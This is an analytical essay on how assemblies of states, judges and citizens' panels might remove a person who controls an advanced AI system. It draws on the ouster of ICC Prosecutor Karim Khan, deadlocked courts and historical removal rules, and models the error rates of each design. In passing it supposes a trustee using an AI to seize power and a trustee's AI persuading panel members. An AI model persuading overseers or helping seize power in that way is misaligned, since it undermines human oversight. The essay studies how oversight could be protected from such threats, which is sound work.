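Under the rule for judges, the other 17 judges vote first. They understand the job best, but they are judging a colleague, and six of them can end the case before any state votes. The rule for deputies gives the Prosecutor a veto, which is sensible if the Prosecutor is honest but would protect a deputy who had helped the Prosecutor do wrong.

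Nobody has to screen a case against the Prosecutor. Six days before the vote on Karim Khan in July 2026, Opinio Juris' *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* (2026) argued that the safeguards for judges, or similar ones, should have covered him too. Just Security's *Before the Assembly* credits the legal scholar Terje Einarsen with developing this concern, that states could dismiss a Prosecutor for indicting a powerful country's officials. It replies that Khan's case was nothing like a summary dismissal, because it involved a year-long outside investigation and a panel of judges. That describes his case fairly, but Article 46 requires neither an outside investigation nor a panel, so the next Prosecutor would depend on states choosing to be as careful.

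### Who found the facts about Karim Khan?

The case nearly ended soon after colleagues of the staff member reported her allegations to the court's oversight office in May 2024. The office closed the matter within days because she declined to file a formal complaint, according to Just Security. In a 2025 staff survey, most of those who had suffered harassment or abuse of authority said they never reported it, for fear of retaliation. The first people to notice an AI trustee misusing a system would probably be engineers whose jobs depended on that trustee. If a case could not proceed until one of them signed a complaint, it could be delayed for a long time.

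The UN's internal investigators then took over, although they had no formal mandate under the treaty. Journalists for Justice reports that the investigators interviewed Khan, the complainant and other witnesses between November 2024 and December 2025, and submitted a 150-page report with more than 5,000 pages of material. Three judicial experts reviewed the report for the Bureau, a committee of 21 states that steers the members' assembly. According to BIICL's *What next for the International Criminal Court after ouster of its prosecutor*, the experts applied the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

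The investigators had questioned the witnesses but appear to have made no findings of fact. The judges, who were supposed to say what the facts meant in law, questioned nobody. The Bureau read the same record and in June 2026 reached the opposite conclusion. ABILA (2026), the American branch of the International Law Association, noted much debate over whether the investigators and the judges had applied the right standard of proof. No body was clearly responsible for deciding whom to believe, so people were always likely to go on disputing the facts after the vote.

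The 125 member states received the Bureau's decision, the investigators' report and evidence, the judges' report, and submissions from both sides (listed by the assembly's president in United Nations, *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*). *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Opinio Juris, 2026) had stressed that these documents were mandatory, and that the Bureau faced further requirements because it had departed from the judges' findings. The Bureau recommended that the states meet in private, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they examined the evidence. A motion by Sierra Leone to make removal harder failed, and the states then voted several hours ahead of schedule (Quell, Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*).

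Khan's lawyers said he had a right to speak to the full assembly. Article 46 gives an accused official "full opportunity to present and receive evidence", and Just Security argues that he had used it before the investigators, the judges and the Bureau. Whether that is enough depends on what the states were deciding. They had less need to hear him if they were only judging his fitness for office on facts that others had established, but they should have heard him before dismissing him if they were choosing between two conflicting accounts of the facts.

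The states also voted once, on misconduct and removal together, although the Bureau had planned two votes in its March procedures. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that a finding of serious misconduct needed two-thirds of the states voting. Just Security disagrees, because the treaty sets its own threshold for removing a Prosecutor. The dispute probably didn't affect the result, because well over two-thirds of the states voting backed removal. However, some might have voted differently on misconduct alone.

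ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) reports that Khan cannot appeal his removal, but that ICC staff can take complaints to a labour tribunal in Geneva, and that he intends to use every legal route he has. If the designers of a removal rule do not say who can review a removal, a court they never considered may end up reviewing it.

### The whole case or only a part?

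The judges alone could establish the facts, and the states and citizens could then decide whether those facts are serious enough to justify removal. This would avoid the confusion of Khan's case, but the states and citizens would no longer check the facts.

Suppose bodies find a true charge proved 84% of the time, agree that a grave act is grave 84% of the time, and believe a false charge 10% of the time. Suppose also that all these judgements are independent. A body that decides both whether the charge is true and whether the act is grave then consents to removing a guilty trustee 71% of the time, close to the 70% assumed in earlier examples.

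| Division of work | Innocent trustee removed | Guilty trustee stays |
|---|---|---|
| All three bodies judge the whole case | 0.0006 | 0.65 |
| Judges find the facts; states and citizens judge gravity | 0.071 | 0.41 |
| Two separate panels must both find the charge proved; states and citizens judge gravity | 0.007 | 0.50 |

Dividing the work makes it easier to remove a guilty trustee, because there are fewer chances to refuse. But it also makes removing an innocent one about 120 times as likely, because a single mistake about the facts misleads everyone who relies on them. Adding a second panel of fact-finders removes nine-tenths of that risk but lets somewhat more guilty trustees stay.

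Some overlap is therefore worthwhile despite its drawbacks. A second fact-finder could be a technical team with its own access to the AI system, rather than another court. The states and citizens could also keep the right to refuse consent if they didn't trust the findings.

### States: authority, enforcement and bargaining

No world assembly has the power to remove anyone who controls an advanced AI system, and governments have only begun to discuss much weaker oversight. On November 23, 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he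 suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. In early December this was still a request, and granting it in full would not give governments the power to dismiss a company's directors or trustees.

Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be accountable. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he described two existing UN bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel gives them all the same evidence. Separating discussion from fact-finding is sensible, but if every key-holder in a removal case relied on a single scientific panel, its errors could mislead them all.

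Governments are far from agreeing on AI governance. In the same week, a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the subject by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions and says the United States and the European Union objected. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

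In the three-body example, 129 states must consent, so 79 votes would have been 50 too few. The comparison is rough, because the draft did not need that majority and many governments may have been reacting to its sponsor. But governments could also react to the sponsor of a removal.

States vote with their allies, who are not always their neighbours. According to Just Security, the court's two largest regional groups are Africa, with 33 members, and Latin America and the Caribbean, with 28. Together they have 61 votes, two short of the 63 needed to dismiss a Prosecutor. This threshold gives some protection against regional blocs, but much less against a coalition formed around aid, debt or military protection. Quell and colleagues report that in July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to press members to leave the court, and said that countries under the American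 "security umbrella" would be called upon to reject its jurisdiction over US citizens.

There is also direct evidence that votes attract money. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The increase was largest in years when the council's business mattered most. An assembly that decided who controlled a powerful AI system would give poor countries very valuable votes, and they might reasonably decide to sell them.

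States that dislike a decision can also leave. Three days after Khan's removal, Chad became the fifth country in recent months to begin withdrawing, after Venezuela, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, according to The Straits Times' *International Criminal Court faces challenging search for new prosecutor* (2026). Departures can change how many votes a later decision needs. If two members had left before the vote on Khan, 82 votes would have been exactly two-thirds of the membership. A removal rule should specify which members count if some leave while a case is open.

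States can enforce a decision by seizing computers, freezing bank accounts and ordering a company's staff to stop taking a trustee's instructions. But only a few countries host the leading AI developers and their largest data centres, and a vote by 129 others would not secure access to those sites. If a host government refused to carry out a removal, the assembly could condemn it and perhaps impose sanctions, but would struggle to do much more.

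### Judges: evidence, reasons and appointers

A panel of full-time judges has time to read a long case record and still question witnesses. Reading the 5,000 pages in Khan's case at two minutes a page would take about 167 hours, or roughly four full working weeks. Judges also publish their reasons, so others can see whether a decision follows from the evidence.

The standard of proof that judges choose can settle a case before they hear it. Suppose that wrongly removing a trustee does W units of harm and that failing to remove a bad one does F. If p is the probability that the trustee is bad, removal does less expected harm when (1 − p)W is less than pF, or when p is greater than W/(W + F). If the two errors are equally harmful, the judges should consent when the trustee is more likely than not to be bad.

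The rule should specify the standard of proof, because judges are otherwise likely to borrow one from criminal trials or employment disputes. Lawyers do not agree on a number for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it is 95%. Judges who apply it are acting as if wrongly removing a trustee were 19 times as harmful as wrongly keeping one. That ratio may be right for sending someone to prison, but it is hard to defend when it keeps a trustee in place despite an 80% chance that they are using an AI system to seize power.

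The weakness of judges is that somebody has to appoint them. *Composition and Administration of the Court* describes how the International Criminal Court limits their dependence on the states that do so. States elect its 18 judges by a two-thirds majority of those voting, no two judges may have the same nationality, and nobody may cut their salaries during their terms. Judges serve nine years and, with minor exceptions, cannot stand again, so they have little reason to please the states that chose them. But states still choose the judges, so the two bodies are linked before any case begins.

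Governments can also put pressure on judges they did not choose. In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, Akane (2026), the president of the International Criminal Court (ICC), told the General Assembly that the United States, which is not an ICC member, had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges. She was one of the nine and had to deliver her report by recorded message. On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. A Moscow court had sentenced nine of the ICC's elected officials in December 2025.

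Six judges are enough to block the removal of a colleague, so nine could do it easily. There is no evidence that sanctions have changed any judge's vote, and Akane said the court would continue to act only on the law and the evidence. Still, a government that could frighten half of a judicial panel would have a good chance of protecting a trustee it liked. The judges also cannot count on other states to defend them. When the United States first imposed sanctions, only 79 of the court's 125 members signed a statement rejecting them, according to Just Security.

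A removal body that can meet in only one country gives that country's border officials some power over the result. The International Criminal Court's members moved their 2026 session from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials and some delegations might have been unable to attend, according to the court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

### Citizens chosen by lot

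Organisers usually fill a citizens' panel with two lotteries. They send invitations to addresses drawn at random, then draw the panel from those who accept so that it matches the population by age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households to fill 110 places, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The second lottery can correct for differences between volunteers and the population that the organisers measure, but not for unmeasured ones such as patience or distrust of authority.

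There is no address list for the whole world, so the Global Assembly of 2021 picked 100 places on the map by lottery, giving populous areas a higher chance. Local organisations near each place recruited candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members from among them. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks to discuss the climate and ecological crisis, and presented a non-binding declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

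Unlike an assembly of states, a panel of this kind counts people equally. If the 150 citizens in the three-body example were drawn in proportion to the world's population, about 27 would come from India and 26 from China. Each seat would represent roughly 55 million people, so more than 160 of the 193 states could expect less than one seat. Their governments would probably call that unfair, with some justification if the trustee's decisions affected small countries in particular ways.

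Chance also affects the result when opinion is close to the threshold. If 65% of all people would favour removal after hearing the case, a random panel of 150 would reach the required 90 votes about 91% of the time. If 55% would favour it, the panel would still reach 90 about one time in eight.

People on these panels change their minds. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, gave them balanced briefings and let them question experts. Compared with a control group, the participants moved towards the other party on divisive policies and disliked its supporters less. But discussion can also make people more extreme. When David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs talk in small groups with people from their own city, nearly every group's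 views became more extreme.

The difference probably comes from who took part and how the organisers ran the discussions. Fishkin's groups mixed people with opposing views and had trained moderators, while the Colorado groups were like-minded. The organisers of a citizens' panel therefore have a great deal of influence. Someone who controlled the briefing papers or the choice of witnesses might not need to bribe any members.

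Researchers have also scored what participants say. EuroPolis, a 2009 meeting of citizens from across the European Union, is one of the best-studied cases. Marlène Gerber and colleagues found that some participants met every standard of good deliberation, and that people changed their opinions more often when speakers gave reasons. They also found working-class members were less likely to make high-quality contributions. A worldwide panel would have wider gaps in education, and many members would hear the case through interpreters.

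AI companies have begun to consult citizens' panels. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on AI agents with Meta, Oracle and several other companies, for participants in the United States and India. Participants gave their views on how AI products should behave, which the companies were free to ignore. The forum provided useful experience of explaining AI to the public, but judging whether a named person has abused power over an AI is a very different task.

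### Can a panel resist pressure?

There is little evidence on how well citizens' panels resist manipulation, because few people have had a reason to attack a panel that can only advise. The process of choosing members has failed at least once. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to drop seven of its 99 members in 2018, after it emerged that a recruiter for a polling company had found them through personal contacts. Nobody showed that the recruiter was trying to change the result, but one employee had bypassed random selection for 7% of the seats.

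Criminal juries are a better test because their decisions are binding. During a fraud trial in Minneapolis in 2024, a woman left a bag with about $120,000 in cash at a juror's home and promised more for an acquittal. The juror called the police. The judge replaced her and isolated the other jurors.

At that price, bribing the 61 citizens who can block a removal in the three-body example would cost about $7.3 million, which is little compared with the value of an AI developer. But each offer risks exposure. If each citizen had a 10% chance of reporting the bribe, the chance that none of them would report it is about one in 600. For the four judges who can block a removal, that chance is about two in three, assuming each is as likely to report as a citizen. A large panel is therefore harder to bribe secretly, even if each citizen is easier to tempt than a judge.

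Citizens' panels compare less favourably on threats, which frighten people into silence, and on persuasion by a trustee's own AI, which breaks no obvious rule. Citizens also lack a judge's bodyguards and pension after the vote, so those who voted for removal could have good reason to be afraid if the trustee survives it.

### Panels that have removed officials

Some ordinary juries have binding power to remove people from office, though no modern citizens' assembly is known to have held it. In California, a grand jury can formally accuse a local official of wilful or corrupt misconduct, and a trial jury then decides whether the official must leave office. In 2022 a jury found Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, guilty of such misconduct. She had left office a few days earlier, while the jury was deliberating.

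Smith's jury shows that people chosen by lot can judge a powerful local official on detailed evidence. But the jury had lawyers on both sides and a judge who controlled what it heard, and many citizens' assemblies have neither. A panel that decided whether an AI trustee stayed would need to be much more like a trial than like the Global Assembly.

Ancient Athens routinely relied on such judgements. In the fourth century BC, most officials served for a year and then had to pass an audit, the *euthynai*. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, ten auditors chosen by lot examined each official's accounts and brought the official before a court of 501 jurors, even if no one had complained. Other examiners then sat in the marketplace for three days to hear complaints from any citizen about the rest of the official's conduct.

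The Athenians could also act against officials during the year. The Assembly, a mass meeting open to all citizens, voted about ten times a year on whether officials were doing their jobs well. If the vote went against a general, a jury tried him, and he returned to his post if acquitted. This was a two-body rule like South Korea's, with a political vote followed by a trial. In 430 BC, during a war and a plague, the Athenians removed and fined their leading general, Pericles. They re-elected him soon afterwards, so they may have decided that removing him was a mistake.

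When the Athenians let one body do everything, the result was worse. In 406 BC the Assembly judged eight generals who had won a sea battle but failed to rescue shipwrecked sailors. It condemned them all in a single vote and executed the six who were in the city. The historian Xenophon says the Athenians soon regretted it.

Athens also protected its juries from bribery. The *Constitution of the Athenians* names the politician Anytus, on trial for losing a fortress, as the first to bribe a jury. By the later fourth century, officials assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so a briber could not know whom to approach. The organisers of a panel for AI trustees could copy this by training a large pool and drawing the 150 members just before the hearing.

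Athenian juries excluded women, slaves and foreigners, and trials lasted at most a day, which is too short for any jury to learn what an advanced AI system had done. But the Athenian practice of auditing everyone on a fixed date would work well in other settings. No frightened employee would have to start the case, and facing an inquiry would not itself be a sign of guilt.

### The three bodies side by side

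| | Assembly of states | Panel of judges | Citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can call on experts and enforce a decision, but cannot easily question witnesses | Can test a long record and explain the result, but may know little about AI | Can judge gravity after a balanced hearing, but has little time for 5,000 pages |
| Exposure to capture | Aid, threats and alliances | Appointers and sanctions; few members to win over | Organisers, briefings and threats; bribes are hard to hide |
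| Speed | Khan's case took 26 months from first report to vote | South Korea's court took 63 to 111 days over presidents | The Global Assembly took 11 weeks; Athenian juries took a day |
| Legitimacy | Legal authority, including that of governments nobody elected | Published reasons and known procedures | Resembles the public, but the public did not choose its members |

The times are for very different tasks, so they show what is possible but not which body is fastest. Much of the delay in Khan's case came from inventing a procedure along the way. Replacing an official also takes time. According to the International Criminal Court's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*, the members plan to elect his successor in December 2027, 17 months after they removed him. If an AI trustee had to be removed quickly, a successor would need to be chosen in advance.

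The most natural division would let any of the three bodies start a case. The judges and a separate technical team would establish the facts, and the states and citizens would read both sets of findings before deciding whether to consent. Guterres complained in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent". Of the three bodies, only a citizens' panel chosen by lot could give something like the consent of ordinary people, including those whose governments don't let them vote.

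It is less clear whether removal should also require the judges' consent. If it does, they can insist on legal grounds, but, like South Korea's court, they might have to block the removal of a trustee that is merely incompetent. The International Criminal Court's treaty partly avoids this problem because it allows removal for inability as well as for misconduct. A similar ground for AI trustees would let judges consent without finding anyone guilty. But a hostile majority could abuse such a vague ground, as Ecuador's Congress did when it declared a healthy president mentally incapacitated.

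## What should happen while the bodies disagree or one cannot act?

Suppose the states and the citizens' panel have voted to remove an AI trustee, but the all-three rule also requires the judges' consent. The trustee stays in office if the judges hear the evidence and disagree, if they keep postponing the hearing, or if their panel has too many empty seats to produce six votes.

A removal rule has to let an honest refusal stand, since otherwise the judges' consent would only be advisory. The rule can set a deadline to limit delay and provide substitutes for a body that has lost its members. But people who disable a body rarely admit it, and they often have a real complaint about how the body has done its job.

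### An appeals court with no judges

When governments bring a dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel rules first, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body. That body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The WTO's member governments appoint them by consensus, so a single government can block every appointment. The United States did this for more than two years, and by December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal.

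On November 24, 2026, a group of 132 governments, about four-fifths of the membership, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that this has "exacted real costs on U.S. interests". The complaint may have merit, but blocking appointments lets one government act on it without convincing anyone else.

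The empty court also helps whoever loses before a panel, because the panel's ruling does not bind the loser while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court without judges stays pending indefinitely. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February the United States blocked appointments to the court for the 95th time and appealed a ruling against its tax credits.

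Some governments have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. Their agreement covers only disputes among themselves, so a government that prefers the empty court can decline to join. In October 2026 WTO members also discussed making panel rulings final. If a panel's ruling stood whenever nobody could hear an appeal, a government that expected to lose would gain nothing by keeping the court empty.

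### Taiwan's missing justices

Taiwan's Constitutional Court should have 15 justices. Seven left when their terms ended on October 31, 2024, and that December the opposition parties, which control the legislature, rejected all seven of President Lai Ching-te's nominees. They also raised the court's quorum to at least ten justices, which the remaining eight could not meet. The old rule required two-thirds of the justices in office, so six of the eight could have decided a case.

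In *Judicial Bootstrapping or Constitutional Hardball?*, Kuo (2026) calls this retaliation against a court that had just struck down the opposition's main legislation. He also describes how, with fewer than ten justices, a majority of those in office could still dismiss a petition, but the court could not rule in a petitioner's favour.

On December 19, 2025, five of the eight justices met and struck down the amendment. The other three stayed away and called the judgment void. Even the old quorum would have required six, so the five relied on what they called an extreme exception. The Taiwan Constitutional Court's *About the Court* now describes the amendment as invalid because the legislative process was seriously flawed and the amendment violated the separation of powers.

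The court has kept working since then, and its news page lists five judgments in 2026 by mid-June. Lu's *The Cost of Government Deadlock* (2026) describes the validity of such rulings as contested and counts more than 300 cases waiting. *Standing accused by some justices themselves again* (2026), a post on a constitutional law blog, criticises the five justices for using one judgment to strike down an already defunct precedent from 1940 instead of saving their authority for cases about constitutional rights.

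The legislature rejected a second set of seven nominees in July 2025. In May 2026 an opposition legislator blamed Lai for not sending a third, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). So legislators can disable the court by rejecting nominees, a president by nominating no one, and a few justices by not attending.

In December 2025 the opposition began impeaching Lai. Taiwan's Constitutional Court makes the final decision on a presidential impeachment, but the opposition had disabled it with an amendment requiring a quorum of ten justices. The quorum applied to impeachment trials too, so no court could have heard the case. The motion never got that far because it failed in May 2026 with 56 votes for and 50 against, 20 short of the two-thirds it needed.

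The five justices also had to decide whether they were still a court, a question nobody should have to judge in their own case. For AI trustees, an outside office could certify whether each body has enough members to act. Setting the quorum is harder. A fixed number lets an attacker stop the body from acting by emptying seats, while a share of the members in office lets an attacker shrink the body until a few allies control it. A designer who uses a share therefore also needs a minimum number and a reliable way to refill seats.

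One response to a blocked appointment is to punish the official responsible, as a Seoul court did on November 30, 2026, when it sentenced Han Duck-soo, South Korea's former acting president, to three years in prison, partly for withholding three appointments to the Constitutional Court. The Korea Times' *Ex-PM Han sentenced to 3 years in prison in dereliction of duty* (2026) reports the finding that he did it to impede impeachment proceedings, and Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-PM Han sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026) adds that he had exploited the Constitutional Court's shortage of judges. The sentence may deter the next acting president, but it came 23 months after the refusal. Punishment also suits an official with a duty to appoint better than a legislator who votes against a nominee, and a prison sentence cannot be imposed on a government that withholds its consent at the WTO.

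### Deadlines and defaults

A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. Taiwan's amendment gave the president two months to nominate new justices, but the legislature could still reject every name. The rule for removing AI trustees has to state how to count a body that has not voted in time. The table uses the earlier error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and assumes that one of the three bodies is missing.

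| Rule | Missing body counts as | Wrongful removal | Failed removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Refusing | 0 | 1 |
| All three | Consenting | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Two of three | Refusing | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Two of three | Consenting | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The two middle rows match because in both cases the two remaining bodies must agree. Either default gives someone a reason to disable a body. If a missing body counts as refusing, a bad trustee's supporters will try to empty the judges' panel. If it counts as consenting, a hostile government will try to empty the panel, because it would then have to win over only the states and the citizens.

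A trustee can also stall until the deadline passes, for instance by withholding the AI system's logs. The rule could pause the countdown until the logs arrive, but then withholding them would give the trustee more time in power unless someone had already suspended the trustee.

### Substitutes and falling thresholds

Substitute members are the simplest way to fill empty seats. Members can also stay on after their terms end until successors take over, as judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court do. JURIST's *national human rights review raises concerns over Constitutional Court deadlock* (2026) reports that critics want something similar in Taiwan. But a party that likes the old members may then block new ones. Spain's judicial council stayed in office for more than five years after its term ended in 2018 because the main parties could not agree on replacements.

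Acting appointments give whoever chooses the substitutes a reason to create vacancies. Lu notes that Taiwan's president alone has chosen the acting heads of several institutions, which removes the legislature's say. When the election commission fell below its legal minimum membership in 2025, the legislature filled four seats with its own nominees instead of the president's.

Naming alternates in advance reduces this danger, and so does giving the choice to someone who did not cause the delay. In Germany, for example, each chamber of parliament elects half of the Constitutional Court, and since December 2024 the constitution has allowed one chamber to fill a seat if the other takes too long.

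Another remedy for deadlock is a threshold that falls over time. Suppose removal requires the consent of all three bodies for the first 30 days and any two after that, and no body changes its mind. The bodies then remove a bad trustee at once 34.3% of the time, after 30 days 44.1% of the time, and never 21.6% of the time. This rule removes the same trustees as a two-of-three rule, but some of them later, so a designer who thinks two of three is too weak should reject it too.

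People who know that the threshold will fall also have less reason to compromise. In 1996 Pope John Paul II changed the rules for electing a pope so that, after about 30 failed ballots, the cardinals could choose one by an absolute majority instead of two-thirds. A bare majority could then wait for the lower threshold, and Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007.

An accuser can get a similar effect by bringing the same case repeatedly. If the bodies judged it afresh each time, ten attempts under a two-of-three rule would remove a good trustee about 25% of the time, compared with 2.8% for one attempt. If all three bodies had to agree, ten attempts would succeed about 1% of the time.

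### Suspension under the Twenty-fifth Amendment

An interim suspension, which takes away a trustee's powers while the bodies decide on removal, can require fewer consents than removal because a mistaken suspension is easier to undo. Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, works this way when a president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office".

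The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, now eight of 15, can tell Congress in writing that the president is unable to serve. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president. If the president replies in writing that no inability exists, those who made the declaration have four days to repeat it. If they do, Congress must decide within 21 days. The president returns unless two-thirds of each house vote that the inability continues.

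Nine people can therefore suspend a president, but if the president objects, keeping the suspension in force takes the votes of up to 290 representatives and 67 senators. That is harder than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House. If Congress misses its deadline, the president returns to power without a vote. South Korea's suspensions, by contrast, have no end date, so a delay there keeps the accused official out of power.

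Nobody has used section 4, but it has visible weaknesses. The vice president gains the president's powers by signing the declaration. A president who hears of the plan could dismiss department heads before they sign. The text is also unclear about who holds power during the four days after the president objects, although its drafters meant the vice president to keep it. With an AI trustee, similar doubt could leave engineers with contradictory orders from two people, so the rule must specify whose orders count at any given moment.

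A body should also need less evidence to suspend a trustee than to remove one. Suppose leaving a bad trustee in power during the inquiry would do ten times as much harm as suspending a good one. The earlier formula for the standard of proof then justifies suspension once the chance that the trustee is bad exceeds one in 11.

Suspension gives the bodies time to decide, but it does not fix the weakness of a strict removal rule. If any one body can suspend and all three must agree to remove, the earlier error rates imply that a bad trustee is suspended 97.3% of the time but removed only 34.3% of the time. In the remaining 63% of cases, the trustee returns after a suspension and may know who voted for removal. A good trustee is suspended 27.1% of the time, and a hostile body could time a suspension so that the trustee misses an important decision. Banning repeat suspensions on the same facts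 would limit that abuse.

### Terms that end unless the bodies renew them

A designer can avoid many of these problems by making the trustee's power expire. A trustee with a one-year term would need the bodies' consent to stay. If every body attends and votes honestly, each renewal rule gives the same results as some removal rule.

| Consents needed to renew | Equivalent removal rule | Good trustee leaves | Bad trustee stays |
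|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one body can remove | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Any two | Any two can remove | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Any one | All three must agree to remove | 0.1% | 65.7% |

Under unanimous renewal, a good trustee has to satisfy all three bodies every time. The trustee's chance of being renewed five times in a row is about 21% if the bodies' errors are independent from year to year. Any one of the bodies could also demand favours in return for its vote.

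Unanimous removal and unanimous renewal give different results when a body is absent. Under unanimous renewal, an empty panel of judges ends the trustee's term, so a government could remove a good trustee just by blocking the appointment of judges.

Expiring terms can also leave nobody in charge. The terms of all 29 members of Taiwan's Control Yuan, which investigates official misconduct, were due to end on July 31, 2026. In September opposition legislators rejected all 27 of the president's nominees, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026). Staggered terms help because one missed renewal then removes only one trustee, but vacancies still accumulate in a long deadlock. Lu calculates that if the vacancies on Taiwan's Constitutional Court last until the 2028 elections and one party wins both the presidency and the legislature, that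 party could appoint 11 of the 15 justices.

### Who takes over?

Germany's constitution allows the Bundestag, the lower house, to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one with a majority of all its members. Its drafters remembered the Weimar Republic, where parties that agreed on nothing else could unite to bring down a government. They also required 48 hours between the motion and the vote.

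The Bundestag has tried this twice. In 1982 it replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl. In 1972 an attempt to replace Willy Brandt fell two votes short, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote.

Requiring the bodies to agree on a successor before removing an AI trustee would prevent a gap in control, but it would also give them something else to disagree about. Suppose each body that favours removing a bad trustee has an 80% chance of accepting the proposed successor. Under the all-three rule, the chance of removal falls from 34.3% to 17.6%. The trustee's allies could accept every charge against it and still block removal by objecting to the successor.

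The bodies could instead approve a deputy when they approve the trustee. The deputy would take over at once, but might have an interest in encouraging complaints, like a vice president under section 4, or might be the trustee's ally. As a safeguard, the deputy could serve only as a caretaker, able to fix security faults and keep existing services running but not to start training a new model, release one or give anyone new access. Leaving the post empty would be riskier, because nobody would be in charge of responding if hackers attacked the system.

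### Months against seconds

Delay is more harmful here than in most institutions because AI is progressing so quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

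| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Stopping a job's model output at OpenAI | Within 35 seconds of the order |
| A contested suspension under section 4 | Up to 25 days after the president objects, or 27 if Congress has to assemble |
| One doubling of AI time horizons | About 110 days |
| Removal of President Yoon | 122 days after he declared martial law |
| The legislature's stage of President Lai's impeachment | Nearly five months |
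| Removal of Karim Khan | 26 months after the first report |
| WTO Appellate Body unable to hear appeals | Almost seven years so far |

If the trend continued, time horizons would more than double during a case as long as Yoon's and grow about 150-fold during one as long as Khan's. METR's tasks are largely software work, so these figures don't measure how much damage a bad trustee could do. But the trustee could easily move to a far more capable AI system before the bodies finished a case about the old one.

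A computing job can be stopped much faster than institutions can reach a decision. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company built this system for its own use, so a removal rule would have to give outsiders the right to issue the order and require staff to obey it. Stopping a job also leaves the trustee in office, with the power to start another.

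These speeds favour freezing the trustees' powers first and judging the case later. A freeze could preserve the logs and stop new training, releases and changes to who can use the model. Members of each body could take turns on call, because an assembly of 193 states cannot meet at short notice. The freeze should end within days unless a second body confirms it, so that one captured body cannot keep it in place for long.

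A freeze can also help a company's rivals. If all development at one company stopped for 21 days while its rivals followed METR's trend, the time horizons of the rivals' models would grow by about 14%. A government that wanted its own developers to catch up might therefore accuse a good trustee just to trigger a freeze. It would gain less if the freeze covered only the actions in the complaint.

### From complaint to replacement

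Here is how a case might run in the three-body example, under the all-three rule. The dates are invented.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | An engineer reports that the trustee has secretly copied a model. Three judges on call freeze the trustee's powers, and the deputy becomes caretaker | Members on call for either other body can order the freeze |
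| March 4 | Members on call for a second body confirm the freeze | The freeze ends, but the inquiry continues |
| March 8 | Organisers draw 150 citizens and 30 reserves, and an outside office checks that every body can act | Alternates named earlier fill the empty seats |
| March 29 | The judges and a separate technical team publish their findings | The bodies use the evidence they have, and can count withheld logs against the trustee |
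| April 3 to 7 | The trustee answers the findings before all three bodies | The trustee can answer in writing |
| April 10 | Officials open the sealed votes of all three bodies together | The votes stay sealed, and alternates for the missing body vote by April 20 |
| April 30 | Any remaining suspension ends | No body can extend it |
| May 30 | The three bodies approve a new trustee | The next person on a list they approved earlier takes office |

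If 135 states, seven judges and 98 citizens vote for removal, the trustee loses office on April 10, 40 days after the complaint. If only five judges agree, the panel has honestly refused. The trustee returns to office that day, and nobody can bring the same case again without new evidence.

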